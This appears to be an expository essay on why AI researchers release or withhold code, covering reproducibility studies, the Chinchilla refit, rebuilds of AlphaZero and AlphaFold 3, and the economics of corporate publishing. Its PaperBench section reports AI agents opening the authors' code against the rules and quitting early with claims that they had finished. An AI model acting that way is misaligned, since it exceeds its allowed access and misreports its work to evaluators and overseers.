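Timing may also explain part of the fall. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected their citation counts in January 2026. If they downloaded the repositories at about the same time, NeurIPS authors had had only a month or so since their conference, and some who meant to release code won't have done so yet. The two latest conferences of 2025, ICCV in October and NeurIPS in December, had the largest falls. But some authors never release the code they promise, and the team easily found repositories still promising code more than a year later. A second count of the same papers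 in 2027 would show how much of the fall was due to late releases.

Smaller conferences have been catching up with the large ones. In *Eleven Years of BRACIS*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2026) searched the text of papers from the Brazilian Conference on Intelligent Systems for links to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. The share of papers with at least one link rose from 8.9 percent in 2015 to a peak of 57.3 percent in 2023. They counted links to data as well as code and didn't open them, so these figures are more comparable to Coakley and colleagues' than to Hicsonmez and colleagues'.

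### Do papers with code get more citations?

Preparing code for strangers takes time and may expose mistakes, so advocates of releasing code often tell authors that it will bring them citations. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. Zhou and colleagues had already found a gap at NeurIPS. In every year they studied, the median paper with code had at least as many citations as the median paper without it, and the most-cited 1 percent of papers from 2016 to 2020 all had code.

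A gap of that size could appear even if releasing code had no effect on citations. Suppose that famous groups publish 100 papers in total and unknown groups publish another 100. Papers from the famous groups get 40 citations each, with or without code, and 80 of them come with code. Papers from the unknown groups get 10 citations each, with or without code, and 20 of them come with code. The 100 papers with code then average (80 × 40 + 20 × 10) / 100 = 34 citations, more than double the average of (20 × 40 + 80 × 10) / 100 = 16 for the 100 papers without code.

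A paper's topic can also make releasing code seem to bring citations, since a paper on a fashionable subject may be more likely both to have code and to be cited. So can quality, because authors who are sure of their results have less to fear from publishing the program. Attention may also lead authors to release code, because they get e-mails asking for it. Hicsonmez and colleagues recorded whether code was available when they looked, not when it was released, so they can't tell these explanations apart, and they say their finding is only a correlation.

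In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) showed that the usual method is fragile, then tried a more careful one. He took papers from psychology, economics and social science whose results other researchers had tried to repeat, and tested whether those whose results were successfully repeated got more citations. He found no link using Google Scholar's citation counts but a strong one using Semantic Scholar's, even though the two databases agree closely on individual papers. The usual method also pools fields that cite at very different rates.

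Raff therefore built a statistical model of how many citations a paper receives each year and applied it to machine learning papers that he had earlier tried to program from their descriptions. Papers whose authors had released code received citations at a higher rate, as did papers whose results he had managed to reproduce. This is better evidence than a comparison of averages, because the model also controlled for factors such as the number of tables and references. But it did not control for how well known the authors were, the main worry in the example above. Raff had also chosen many of the papers because they interested him, a bias he warned about himself.

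Almeida and colleagues got a different answer from the Brazilian conference. Among papers at least three years old, the 208 with a link to code or data averaged 12.5 citations and the 486 without averaged 7.2, but the median was 4 in both groups. Nearly all of the difference in averages comes from one paper with 1,008 citations, on a Portuguese language model called BERTimbau. Without it, the average for papers with links would be about 7.7. A test based on the papers' citation ranks, which a single outlier barely affects, showed no meaningful difference (p = 0.47, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost half the time).

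The Brazilian result is compatible with the others. The median paper there has two citations, and most of the papers are behind a paywall, so few people get far enough to want the code. At NeurIPS the medians differed as well as the averages, so a handful of famous papers can't explain the whole gap. Almeida and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Goyal and colleagues, which compared papers whose authors had created a GitHub repository to similar papers whose authors hadn't, and put the advantage at about 20 percent. Matching can only account for differences that researchers measure, so even that may be too high. The best guess is that code brings some extra citations at conferences with many readers, probably much closer to 20 percent more than to twice as many.

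The rewards also vary widely around the average. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked at which earlier repositories authors thanked in their own code. The most popular fifth received 81.5 percent of the acknowledgements, so most people who release a program can expect few others to build on it.

Authors may also share code to improve their chances of acceptance. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) gives this as one reason for sharing, since reviewers increasingly ask about reproducibility. But reviewers may pay little attention to the code. Hicsonmez and colleagues reported that 16 of the 74 submissions whose reviews they oversaw at recent computer vision conferences came with code. Only two of the 48 reviews of those 16 papers mentioned the code, and both just said that the reviewer appreciated the effort. The sample is very small and covers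 only computer vision, but it gives authors little reason to expect much credit from reviewers for sharing code.

### Should conferences require code?

Most of the large AI conferences have settled for encouragement. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe the rules at several venues, including some that go further.

| Venue | Rule on code |
|---|---|
| VLDB (databases) | Authors must submit it |
| ASIACCS (computer security) | Authors must submit it or give a valid reason, but nobody evaluated it in 2026 |
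| ICPR (pattern recognition) | Authors of accepted papers can earn a badge from a separate group of reviewers |
| ICML | Authors may submit it, and its availability counts in the decision, but reviewers choose whether to look |
| NeurIPS, ICLR, CVPR, ICCV | Authors are welcome to submit it, and reviewers needn't look |

The best-known opponent of requiring authors to release code is Chris Drummond, a machine learning researcher at Canada's National Research Council. In a 2009 workshop paper, *Replicability is not Reproducibility: Nor is it Good Science*, he argued that rerunning someone's program is the weakest kind of check, useful only for catching fraud. He thought an important result should hold up when other people write their own program and change the details. In 2018 he added that reproducibility isn't essential to science, that misconduct does little real harm, and that a code requirement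 would push reviewers towards judging papers on narrow technical grounds.

Gundersen and Kjensmo agree that a result means more if it holds up with newly written code, and most if it also holds on new data. But they draw the opposite conclusion about publishing, because authors who share only a description save themselves work and make more for anyone who wants to check the result.

Drummond's claim that rerunning code only catches fraud also seems too narrow, because people can read a program as well as run it. Hicsonmez and colleagues list things a reader might find in the code but not in the paper. The authors may have trained the model partly on the test data, or they may have raised the score by averaging the model's answers over several altered copies of each image and barely mentioned it. Many of these are honest mistakes or omissions, but an unexplained high score can still do damage,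 because reviewers may reject later papers for failing to beat it. Citations can't fix this, because authors who withhold their code still get cited.

The practical objections are stronger. A reviewer with several papers to read can't check a program that took months to write, and may not have the machines to run it. Some authors can't release their code for legal reasons or because an employer forbids it. Hicsonmez and colleagues reply to this last objection that if a paper contains enough for a competitor to rebuild the method, secrecy delays the competitor only a little, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value. This reply is a little too simple because, as Coakley and colleagues point out, code makes it quicker for others to build on a method. Authors who release it can therefore lose their lead on the follow-up work, and a lead of a few months can matter a lot to a company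 or a doctoral student.

Coakley and colleagues want conferences to expect code by default and to ask authors who can't share it to say why. There is some evidence that such a rule can work. Heller and colleagues recount that in 2014 the journal *PLOS One* began to require a statement on where readers could find a paper's data, even if it said only that the data were available on request. Almost no articles had such a statement in 2013. By 2015 more than half had one saying that the data were in the article itself or in a public archive. But biological and medical data differ from AI code, and the archive a statement points to may not contain all the data.

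A strict requirement might also drive some authors away, most obviously those at companies. Coakley and colleagues compared the documentation of papers with company authors and purely academic papers on seven items, conference by conference and year by year. The company papers did better in 200 comparisons and the academic ones in 177, a gap small enough to be chance. Company papers had lagged until 2017 and pulled ahead from 2018. Their share of all papers has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that the ones still appearing may be those whose authors had little to hide. If so, a requirement would change little for the companies that still publish, and it can't affect work that is never submitted.

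Hicsonmez and colleagues would also leave code optional, but they would have authors submit the training logs their software already records, the model's answers on the test data, and the short program that scores those answers. One reviewer per paper would run the scoring program and compare the result with the published number. When five experienced reviewers tried this, it took them about 5 minutes with a short script and between 45 minutes and an hour with a longer one. Reviewers would often catch careless mistakes this way, or authors would catch them while preparing the files. A dishonest author could forge the logs and answers, which Hicsonmez and colleagues admit is easy with current AI systems. CVPR already let authors upload training logs in 2026, but only to learn how much computing they had used.

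## Rebuilding a published result

### One researcher and 255 papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) counted how often published methods could be re-implemented from the paper alone. He had spent years programming such methods, many for a machine learning library he was writing, and kept notes on each attempt.

Between 2012 and 2017, Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers, the oldest from 1984. He wrote his own code for each and left out any paper whose code he had seen before he got the method working. He counted an attempt as a success if his program confirmed at least three quarters of the paper's claims. For claims about speed he required only the same order of magnitude, so a method that ran 300 times faster than its rival could pass even if the paper had reported 700. By these rules he succeeded with 162 papers, or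 63.5 percent.

Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which ones were associated with successful reproduction. The table lists the most informative features, with percentages calculated from his counts.

| Feature | Papers | Successfully re-implemented |
|---|---|---|
| He needed one reading to write the program | 45 | 100% |
| Two or three readings | 78 | 90% |
| Four or five readings | 57 | 58% |
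| Six or more readings | 75 | 19% |
| Authors stated their settings | 192 | 72% |
| Authors did not state their settings | 55 | 38% |
| Mainly experimental | 80 | 83% |
| Mainly theoretical | 84 | 37% |
| Algorithm written out almost as code | 17 | 82% |
| Algorithm given as a terse list of steps | 57 | 40% |
| No outline of the algorithm | 79 | 73% |
| Needed a computing cluster | 10 | 0% |
| Authors had released code | 136 | 68% |
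| Authors had not released code | 119 | 59% |

The number of times he read a paper predicted success best, but that is partly circular, since he was bound to reread a paper he couldn't get to work. Whether a paper stated its settings is better evidence because he could record that without knowing how the attempt had gone. He succeeded more often with papers that had more tables and less often with those that had more equations per page. A terse list of steps seems to have been worse than no list at all, perhaps because he had to look up each step elsewhere in the paper. The year of publication made no difference.

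The gap between 68 and 59 percent could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that authors who released code wrote better descriptions. Raff never ran the code, so this doesn't show that code is useless.

Raff e-mailed questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85 percent) and one of the 24 whose authors did not (4 percent). Hicsonmez and colleagues compare the 85 percent with his overall success rate of 63.5 percent, but that understates the difference. Raff presumably wrote mostly when he was stuck, so the fair comparison is with the 4 percent. The authors' help may not explain the whole gap, because authors whose methods work may be more willing to discuss them, and Raff suggests that a reply may simply have encouraged him to keep trying. Still, Collins found a similar pattern with lasers, where every laboratory that succeeded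 had talked to somebody who had one working.

These results depend on one man's skill and interests. Raff succeeded with 27 of 28 papers on deep learning and none of the six on Bayesian methods, which probably reflects his background. For some well-known methods, he could also consult lecture notes. The results depend too on how long he kept trying. His longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off, and would have counted as a failure if he had stopped earlier. He did not record why attempts failed, but from memory he blamed unclear notation, missing steps, equations whose derivatives readers had to work out themselves, and small settings that turned out to matter a lot. He rarely suspected that the published results were false.

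*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* describes attempts to repeat 22 highly cited AI studies. The attempts reproduced at least part of the result for six of the seven studies that shared both code and data, and for five of the 15 that shared only data. The difference is large, but it is only a rough measure of how much shared code helps, because the sample is small and authors who share code may be more careful in other ways. Among the studies that shared code, the quality of its documentation didn't seem to matter.

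Some published results can't be reproduced even with the released code. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that training involves random choices, so a second run gives a slightly different score, and many authors don't report how much their scores vary. Some authors also track the test score during training and stop when it is highest, so anyone who runs the same code without doing this will usually get a lower score.

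### Reading the data off a chart

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied how to divide a fixed amount of computing between making a language model larger and training it on more text. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (also called weights) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a program splits text. They concluded that a developer who doubles the number of parameters should also double the number of tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter, and it outperformed models several times its size.

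They reached the rule by three methods. Two compared groups of models directly, and the third fitted a formula to all the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters and a limited number of training tokens. α and β set how fast those terms shrink as N and D grow.

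The third method disagreed with the other two, and the researchers had published the results of individual training runs only as coloured dots on a chart. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, recovered the numbers from the dots. They downloaded the preprint and converted the chart into a format that lists the position and colour of every dot. The positions gave them each model's size and the computing used to train it, and the colours gave them the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the 400 or more results this way, dropped five extreme ones and fitted the same formula to the rest.

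| | DeepMind's fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best number of parameters for Chinchilla's computing budget | 41 billion | 73 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |

The last three rows follow from the formula. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so with a fixed budget a developer who wants 1 percent more parameters has to give up about 1 percent of the tokens. The split is best when that trade no longer changes the loss, which happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The ratio of tokens to parameters changes slowly with the budget, and Besiroglu and colleagues summarise it as about 70 for DeepMind's original fit and about 20 for the refit. The refit therefore agrees with DeepMind's other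 two methods and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

The precision of DeepMind's result had also suggested that something was wrong. DeepMind had reported that the exponent for how model size should grow with computing was between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a range this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

After the first version of the critique came out, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead researchers at DeepMind, explained what had gone wrong. The program that searched for the best values stops when further steps hardly reduce the total error. The team had averaged the error over the data points instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look tiny, so the program stopped too soon. The same thing happened each time they refitted the formula to estimate the uncertainty, so the values hardly moved from where they started and the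 range came out far too narrow.

The researchers also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text, which makes the last term of the formula about 13 percent too large for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded value in comments that the researchers had left in the source files on arXiv.

The refit used second-hand data for only part of the original experiment, but Borgeaud's explanation and the agreement with the other two methods leave little doubt that it is closer to the truth. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports DeepMind's general advice. The ideal ratio remains unsettled. For the largest training runs, Besiroglu and colleagues' range was 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, and researchers are still examining the other methods. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a paper from the same year on systematic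 biases in the second method.

The mistake didn't affect Chinchilla itself, but theorists had tried to explain the published values, and others had used them to work out how to divide computing between training a model and running it. A public correction took two years to appear. If DeepMind had released a table of the 400 results with the fitting code, a reader could have found the problem in an afternoon.

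### Rebuilding AlphaZero

The Chinchilla critics didn't have to train any models, but Raff never succeeded in reproducing a paper that needed a computing cluster. Few results needed a bigger cluster than DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both announced in late 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. AlphaZero used a simpler version of the method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero and lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program.

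In both systems, a neural network takes a position as input, estimates who will win and suggests moves. A search program follows the promising moves further ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network is then trained to predict both the search's choice and the eventual winner. The improved network guides a better search, which produces better games for training.

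DeepMind described this method but released neither the code nor the weights. Volunteers started rebuilding it within months. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) describes how Leela Chess Zero divided the work among volunteers. Anyone could download a program that played games on their own computer and sent them to a central server, which trained a new network once it had tens of thousands of games. Leela Chess Zero beat its first human grandmaster in April 2018, and in February 2019 it won a cup competition against the best conventional chess programs. A sister project, Leela Zero, used the same approach for Go.

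Tian, Ma and colleagues at Facebook (2019) rebuilt DeepMind's AlphaZero for Go in *ELF OpenGo*. They used 2,000 graphics processors to generate games and eight to train the network. DeepMind had used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips to generate games and 64 to train. ELF OpenGo played about 20 million games against itself over 16 days, and was stronger than any human after nine. A single graphics processor would take 49 years to do the work that 2,000 did in those nine days.

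Tian and colleagues tested their Go program against four professionals ranked among the world's top 30, who played five games each. The program had 50 seconds a move and the humans had unlimited time, but the program won all 20 games. That version was an early prototype, and they admitted that they couldn't reproduce it because they had changed its code during training. They then trained the published model in a clean run and measured it as about 150 points stronger than the prototype on the Elo scale, a rating system for players.

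DeepMind's papers left out several details that Tian and colleagues needed. They did not give the constant that balances exploring new moves against following up good ones, or the penalty that stops parallel searches from all examining the same line of play. For AlphaZero, they did not state how many recent games the network learned from at a time, so the Facebook team used the 500,000 given for AlphaGo Zero. It was also unclear whether the setting that makes the program choose less randomly after the thirtieth move applied to the training data as well. DeepMind never disclosed how many machines had generated the games for AlphaGo Zero, so outsiders could not work out what it had cost.

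The rebuilds showed that the method works, since none of these teams could have inherited a mistake from DeepMind's program, but they couldn't show whether DeepMind's training had gone as described. Tian and colleagues found that their model's strength swung up and down during training. The model also never fully learned to read ladders, a simple pattern of forced moves that can run across the whole board. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind's models had the same weakness because they didn't have those models to examine.

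Facebook released its code, models and 20 million games, and others soon built on them. Leela Zero used some of the games played by stronger ELF networks. KataGo, the Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), needed about a fiftieth as much computing as ELF to reach the same strength. *Learning to Play* (2026) also lists a strong Go program from the Chinese company Tencent, with a trained network, and a toolkit that extends the approach to games such as Hex and Othello.

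### AlphaFold 3

DeepMind withheld code again in May 2024, this time for a result that thousands of biologists wanted to use. AlphaFold 3, which it developed with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional shapes that proteins form with other molecules, including DNA and drugs. *Nature* published the paper on 8 May with detailed pseudocode, a program-like outline of the algorithm, but without the code or the weights. Biologists could use a free website instead. At first it allowed ten predictions a day, and it accepted only a short list of small molecules, so they could not test new drug candidates on it.

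*Nature* normally expects authors to make their code available, but it published DeepMind's paper with only pseudocode. Within days, scientists wrote an open letter complaining that the journal had broken its own rules, and more than a thousand people signed it. One of the organisers, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and asked for the code without getting it. The signatories warned that turning the pseudocode into a program of similar accuracy would take months. The editors replied that companies leave much of their research unpublished, and that they wanted to encourage them to publish more. DeepMind promised to release the model to academics within six months.

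Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download it for non-commercial use, but academics had to apply for the weights. By then other teams had produced their own versions of the model.

| Model | Developer | Released | What others could download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, an American start-up | September 2024 | Weights and inference code |
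| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | Autumn 2024 | Weights, training code and inference code |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | Weights, training code and inference code, including for commercial use |

The letter's prediction was about right, since the first of these took four months and Boltz-1 took six. Chai Discovery reported that its model placed small molecules correctly in 77 percent of cases on a standard test, compared with 76 percent for AlphaFold 3. Boltz-1's developers estimated that training AlphaFold 3 took about four times as much computing time as training their own model. The Protenix team reported that they had to clarify ambiguous steps and correct typographical errors in DeepMind's description.

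Each team ran its own tests, and teams tend to get better results for their own models when they do. But several groups reaching roughly the same accuracy is good evidence that the published method works and that its description was nearly complete. The teams also had advantages that people rebuilding other results often lack. Most of the training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, and DeepMind had released the code for the previous version, AlphaFold 2, in 2021. If the data had been private, the teams could have built the network from perfect pseudocode but not trained it.

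Withholding the code gave DeepMind a lead of a few months but did not stop commercial rivals from getting an equivalent model. Academics without the computing power or engineers to rebuild the model had to wait.

### Asking an AI system to write the code

Since 2025 researchers have been testing whether language models can rebuild published results. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and use tools on their own. The agents had to write all the code for 20 papers from ICML 2024 and reproduce the results. They could search the web but weren't allowed to open the authors' code. In 10 of 646 runs an agent did so anyway, and scored zero.

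Working with an author of each paper, Starace and colleagues broke the task into small requirements, 8,316 in all. Some are met if the code for a step looks right, others if the program ran, and others if the result matches the paper. The requirements are grouped, and each group has a weight. Suppose a paper has three main findings with weights 2, 1 and 1, and an agent meets half the requirements for the first, all those for the second and none for the third. Its score is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 50 percent. Before grading, the testers run the agent's program on a clean machine, so an agent can't earn credit by typing the published numbers into a file.

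A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt at rebuilding a result, so another language model does the grading. Its grades agreed reasonably well with those of human graders (F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), and it cost about $66 a paper.

| Model | Average score, standard set-up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% |
| o1 | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% |
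| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% |

Most of the models quit early, claiming that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. When Starace and colleagues prevented this and told the models to work step by step, o1's score rose to 24.4 percent but Claude's fell to 16.1 percent, so the instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. The agents' programs also ran for only five and a half minutes on average, though they were allowed 12 hours.

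Starace and colleagues also hired eight people who had, or were working towards, doctorates in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4 percent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 percent for o1. o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

PaperBench is in one way easier than ordinary re-implementation, because every agent got a note from the authors clarifying unclear points in the paper. Raff had to e-mail authors for such answers, and when they didn't reply, he nearly always failed to reproduce the paper.

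Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper test, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades the code without running it. On this test, o1 scored 43.4 percent. Scores on the two tests were only weakly correlated (0.48 for o1), which makes sense because code that looks right can still contain the sort of mistake that spoiled DeepMind's fit.

Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Paper2Code*, improved the scores by dividing the job into stages. Their system, PaperCoder, plans the files, the order in which to write them and the settings. It then works out what each file must do, and finally writes the code one file at a time, with the earlier files in view. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 51.1 percent on Code-Dev, against 35.4 percent for the same model in a simpler set-up. On ten PaperBench papers that were also graded on running the code and matching the results, it scored 28.5 percent. Hicsonmez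 and colleagues cite an "overall replication rate" of roughly 45 percent for PaperCoder, but that figure comes from Code-Dev, where nobody ran the code.

When Seo and colleagues checked five programs by hand, they needed to change only 0.81 percent of the lines to make them run. Of five programs whose results they examined, four reproduced at least part of the published results, and the fifth failed because it calculated the loss wrongly. Most researchers who judged the code for their own papers thought it would be easier to start from than writing from scratch. Many of the errors were in data preparation, which papers often describe badly.

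A model can grade generated code too generously. When the grading model had only the paper for reference, it gave PaperCoder's programs 4.7 out of 5 and the authors' programs 4.8, although the authors' programs were more than twice as long. When it could compare the generated code with the authors' code, PaperCoder's average fell to about 3.7.

Later scores have been higher, but mostly on Code-Dev, the test that doesn't run the code. In December 2025 a team at the University of Hong Kong reported 73.5 percent on it for a system called DeepCode. On the three papers with human scores, DeepCode got 75.9 percent, against 72.4 percent for the best human attempts. Other groups use smaller versions of the test. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, used a "lite" subset of Code-Dev and limited its simpler agents to an hour, so its scores can't be compared directly with the others.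 The PaperBench and PaperCoder figures also come from models that developers had replaced several times by late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the newest models can do. It is harder to tell whether newer models have memorized the original code, because most of the 20 papers have code online that could have ended up in the training data.

### What cheap re-implementation would change

Starace and colleagues estimated that one 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400, far less than two days of an expert's time. If agents become reliable at this price, withholding code will protect a lead for much less time. The groups that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 needed months, but a good agent might write a first version of the program in a day. Training it would still take as much data and computing as before, so researchers who run small experiments would lose most of their lead, while developers of very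 large models would lose much less.

Authors who want to keep their lead over competitors might write vaguer papers. Leaving out the code no longer helps much if a machine can write it from the text, but leaving out a few settings and the data-cleaning steps might. Reviewers could counter this by running an agent on each submission and asking authors about the places where it had to guess.

Failed attempts would also become more informative if agents got better at rebuilding correct results. If 90 percent of papers are correct, and agents succeed with 30 percent of those and none of the rest, a failure raises the chance that a paper is wrong from 10 percent to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.63), or 14 percent. If agents succeeded with 90 percent of the correct papers, a failure would raise it to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.09), or 53 percent.

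Agents that can rebuild published methods would give researchers a new reason to release their code. Researchers who propose a method have to compare it with earlier ones, and if an earlier method has no official code, they will increasingly use a version written by an agent. A small mistake in that version could make the original method look worse than it is in every later comparison. The original researchers could most easily prevent this by publishing the code they ran.

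## Why companies publish research, and why they hold it back

A university researcher who publishes a new method mostly risks someone else writing the follow-up paper. A company that does the same may help a competitor sell a better product, and citations don't bring in money to pay its staff. Companies still publish, sometimes a great deal, and economists have found several reasons why this can make business sense.

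### What a company gets from publishing

Many researchers want to keep publishing after they leave a university, and a company that lets them may be able to pay them less. The economist Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist in his study had received before accepting one. He compared offers to the same person because the ablest scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which would distort a comparison between different people.

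Stern found that scientists accept lower pay for jobs that let them publish, and the result held when he left out university jobs. It appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person. Suppose Ann has an offer of $110,000 from a company that forbids publishing and one of $100,000 from a company that allows it. Ben, who impressed fewer interviewers, has a single offer of $80,000 from a company that forbids it. The job that allows publishing pays $100,000 and the other two average $95,000, so freedom to publish seems to come with higher pay. But Ann would earn $10,000 less if she took the job that allows publishing.

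In *The Price of Silence*, Roach and Sauermann asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to work for companies with different rules on publishing. The extra pay they wanted for giving up publishing varied widely, and some wanted none. A company that forbids publishing can therefore still hire good people, but it has to pay more for those who care about publishing.

Both studies are about life scientists, who were paid far less than AI companies now offer. But AI companies compete for researchers who built their reputations by publishing. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups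 also differ in career length, so citations alone may not explain the gap.

Apple seems to have begun letting its AI researchers publish in order to recruit more easily. Academics had said that the company's secrecy made hiring hard. In December 2016 Ruslan Salakhutdinov, whom Apple had just hired from Carnegie Mellon to run its AI research, said at the NIPS conference that its researchers would start publishing. One of their first papers won a best paper award at CVPR the following summer. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever also linked openness to recruitment, in an e-mail of January 2016 that the company released eight years later. He expected OpenAI to become less open over time, but called sharing everything "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

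Companies also publish to learn from other people. Hicks (1995), in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management*, argued that organisations barter technical knowledge, so a company needs a reputation for having something to offer. A paper helps because it signals that its authors know more than they have written down. The British laser builders whom Collins studied exchanged knowledge in much this way, through visits and telephone calls. Barter matters less in AI than it did for the laser builders, because anyone can read a preprint or download code without offering anything in return. It still matters for know-how that preprints and code leave out, such as which training runs failed.

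A scientific reputation may also help with investors, customers and regulators, who often can't judge the technology themselves.

Companies that release tools get free help from the people who use them. Facebook's PyTorch became standard partly because researchers elsewhere wrote extensions for it, which Facebook's own engineers could then use. In February 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta (Facebook's name since 2021), told investors that releasing the company's language models let outside developers make them safer and cheaper to run, that popular open software tends to become an industry standard, and that openness helped Meta recruit. He also thought releasing the models did little to weaken Meta's competitive position, because the company's advantage lay in its data and products.

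Publishing a method also stops anyone else from patenting it later, so a company that just wants to be sure it can keep using its own idea can publish a paper instead of applying for a patent.

### What it gives to rivals

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, set the benefits of corporate research against the help that rivals get from it. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, the working version, spelled out the model behind this. Two companies sell competing products, and only one of them does research. The research makes its own product development cheaper, but some of it leaks out and makes the rival's development cheaper too. The company is doing the most profitable amount of research when

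(∂Π₀/∂d₁)(∂d₁/∂r₀) − d₀(∂φ/∂r₀) − γ = 0

Here r₀ is the amount of research, d₀ and d₁ are the amounts of product development by the company and its rival, Π₀ is the company's profit from its products, φ is its cost per unit of development, and γ is the price of a unit of research. The first term is the profit the company loses because its research helps the rival to develop more. The second is the amount the company saves on its own development because φ falls as research rises.

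Suppose, with invented figures, that another $1 million of research would save the company $1.8 million in development. If the leak to the rival costs the company $0.5 million in profit, the research still gains it $0.3 million. If the leak costs $1 million, the company loses $0.2 million by doing the research.

Arora and colleagues looked for this trade-off in about 800,000 papers published by American companies from 1980 to 2015. To measure who used the research, they counted how often a company's own patents and its rivals' patents cited its papers. Companies that had published more were worth more on the stock market, especially if their own patents used the research, but the advantage shrank if rivals' patents used it. Companies published more when they used their research themselves and less when rivals did. Citations by rivals grew faster than companies' citations of their own papers,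 which may help to explain why large companies moved money from research to development.

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center was one of the most inventive corporate laboratories of the 1970s, but Xerox failed to sell some of its discoveries, and Apple, Microsoft and 3Com made use of them. Xerox did sell the laboratory's laser printer, which was close enough to its copier business to pay for the research, at least for a time.

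Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect, although they tried to get closer to it by using tax credits that affected how much rivals patented. It's also unclear how far their results apply to AI. They studied 3,807 listed manufacturers, which leaves out most of the software companies that now do AI research. They also measured research by publications, so they couldn't distinguish a study that a company finished but didn't publish from one it never did. An AI company decides separately how much research to do and how much to publish, so it can spend more than ever on research while publishing less of it.

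### Why patents don't solve the problem

A drug company can publish a discovery and still own it, because a patent on a molecule stops others from selling it for years. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, says in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a report for a Chinese science newspaper, that AI companies often get little in return for disclosing an advance. The usual example is the Transformer. Google patented parts of it, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla points out in the same report that nobody pays Google for it.

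A drug company can easily show that a rival is selling its patented molecule, but an AI company usually can't see how a rival trains its models, because the training happens in a private data centre and the finished model may show no trace of the method. Rivals can also change a patented method slightly so that the patent no longer covers it. American courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas, which is a problem for AI companies because most inventions in the field are mathematical. In April 2025 the US appeals court that hears patent cases ruled, in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, that companies can't patent merely applying established machine-learning methods to a new kind of data.

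Patents are slow to obtain. Google waited about two years for its Transformer patent, and by then other companies had built several models on the design. It is also unclear whether Google would gain by suing, since its rivals have patents too and could countersue. Google also has a patent on dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but every major framework includes dropout.

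The alternative is a trade secret, which the law protects only as long as its owner keeps it confidential. A company can sue an employee who steals its files, but not a rival who works out the method independently. The value of a secret therefore depends mostly on how long rivals would take to work it out.

### What a six-month embargo buys

Let v be what a lead is worth to the company per month, T the number of months until rivals would find the method themselves, and B the total value of publishing, in easier hiring, reputation and so on. Publishing today gives away the whole lead, so it makes sense only if

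B > v × T

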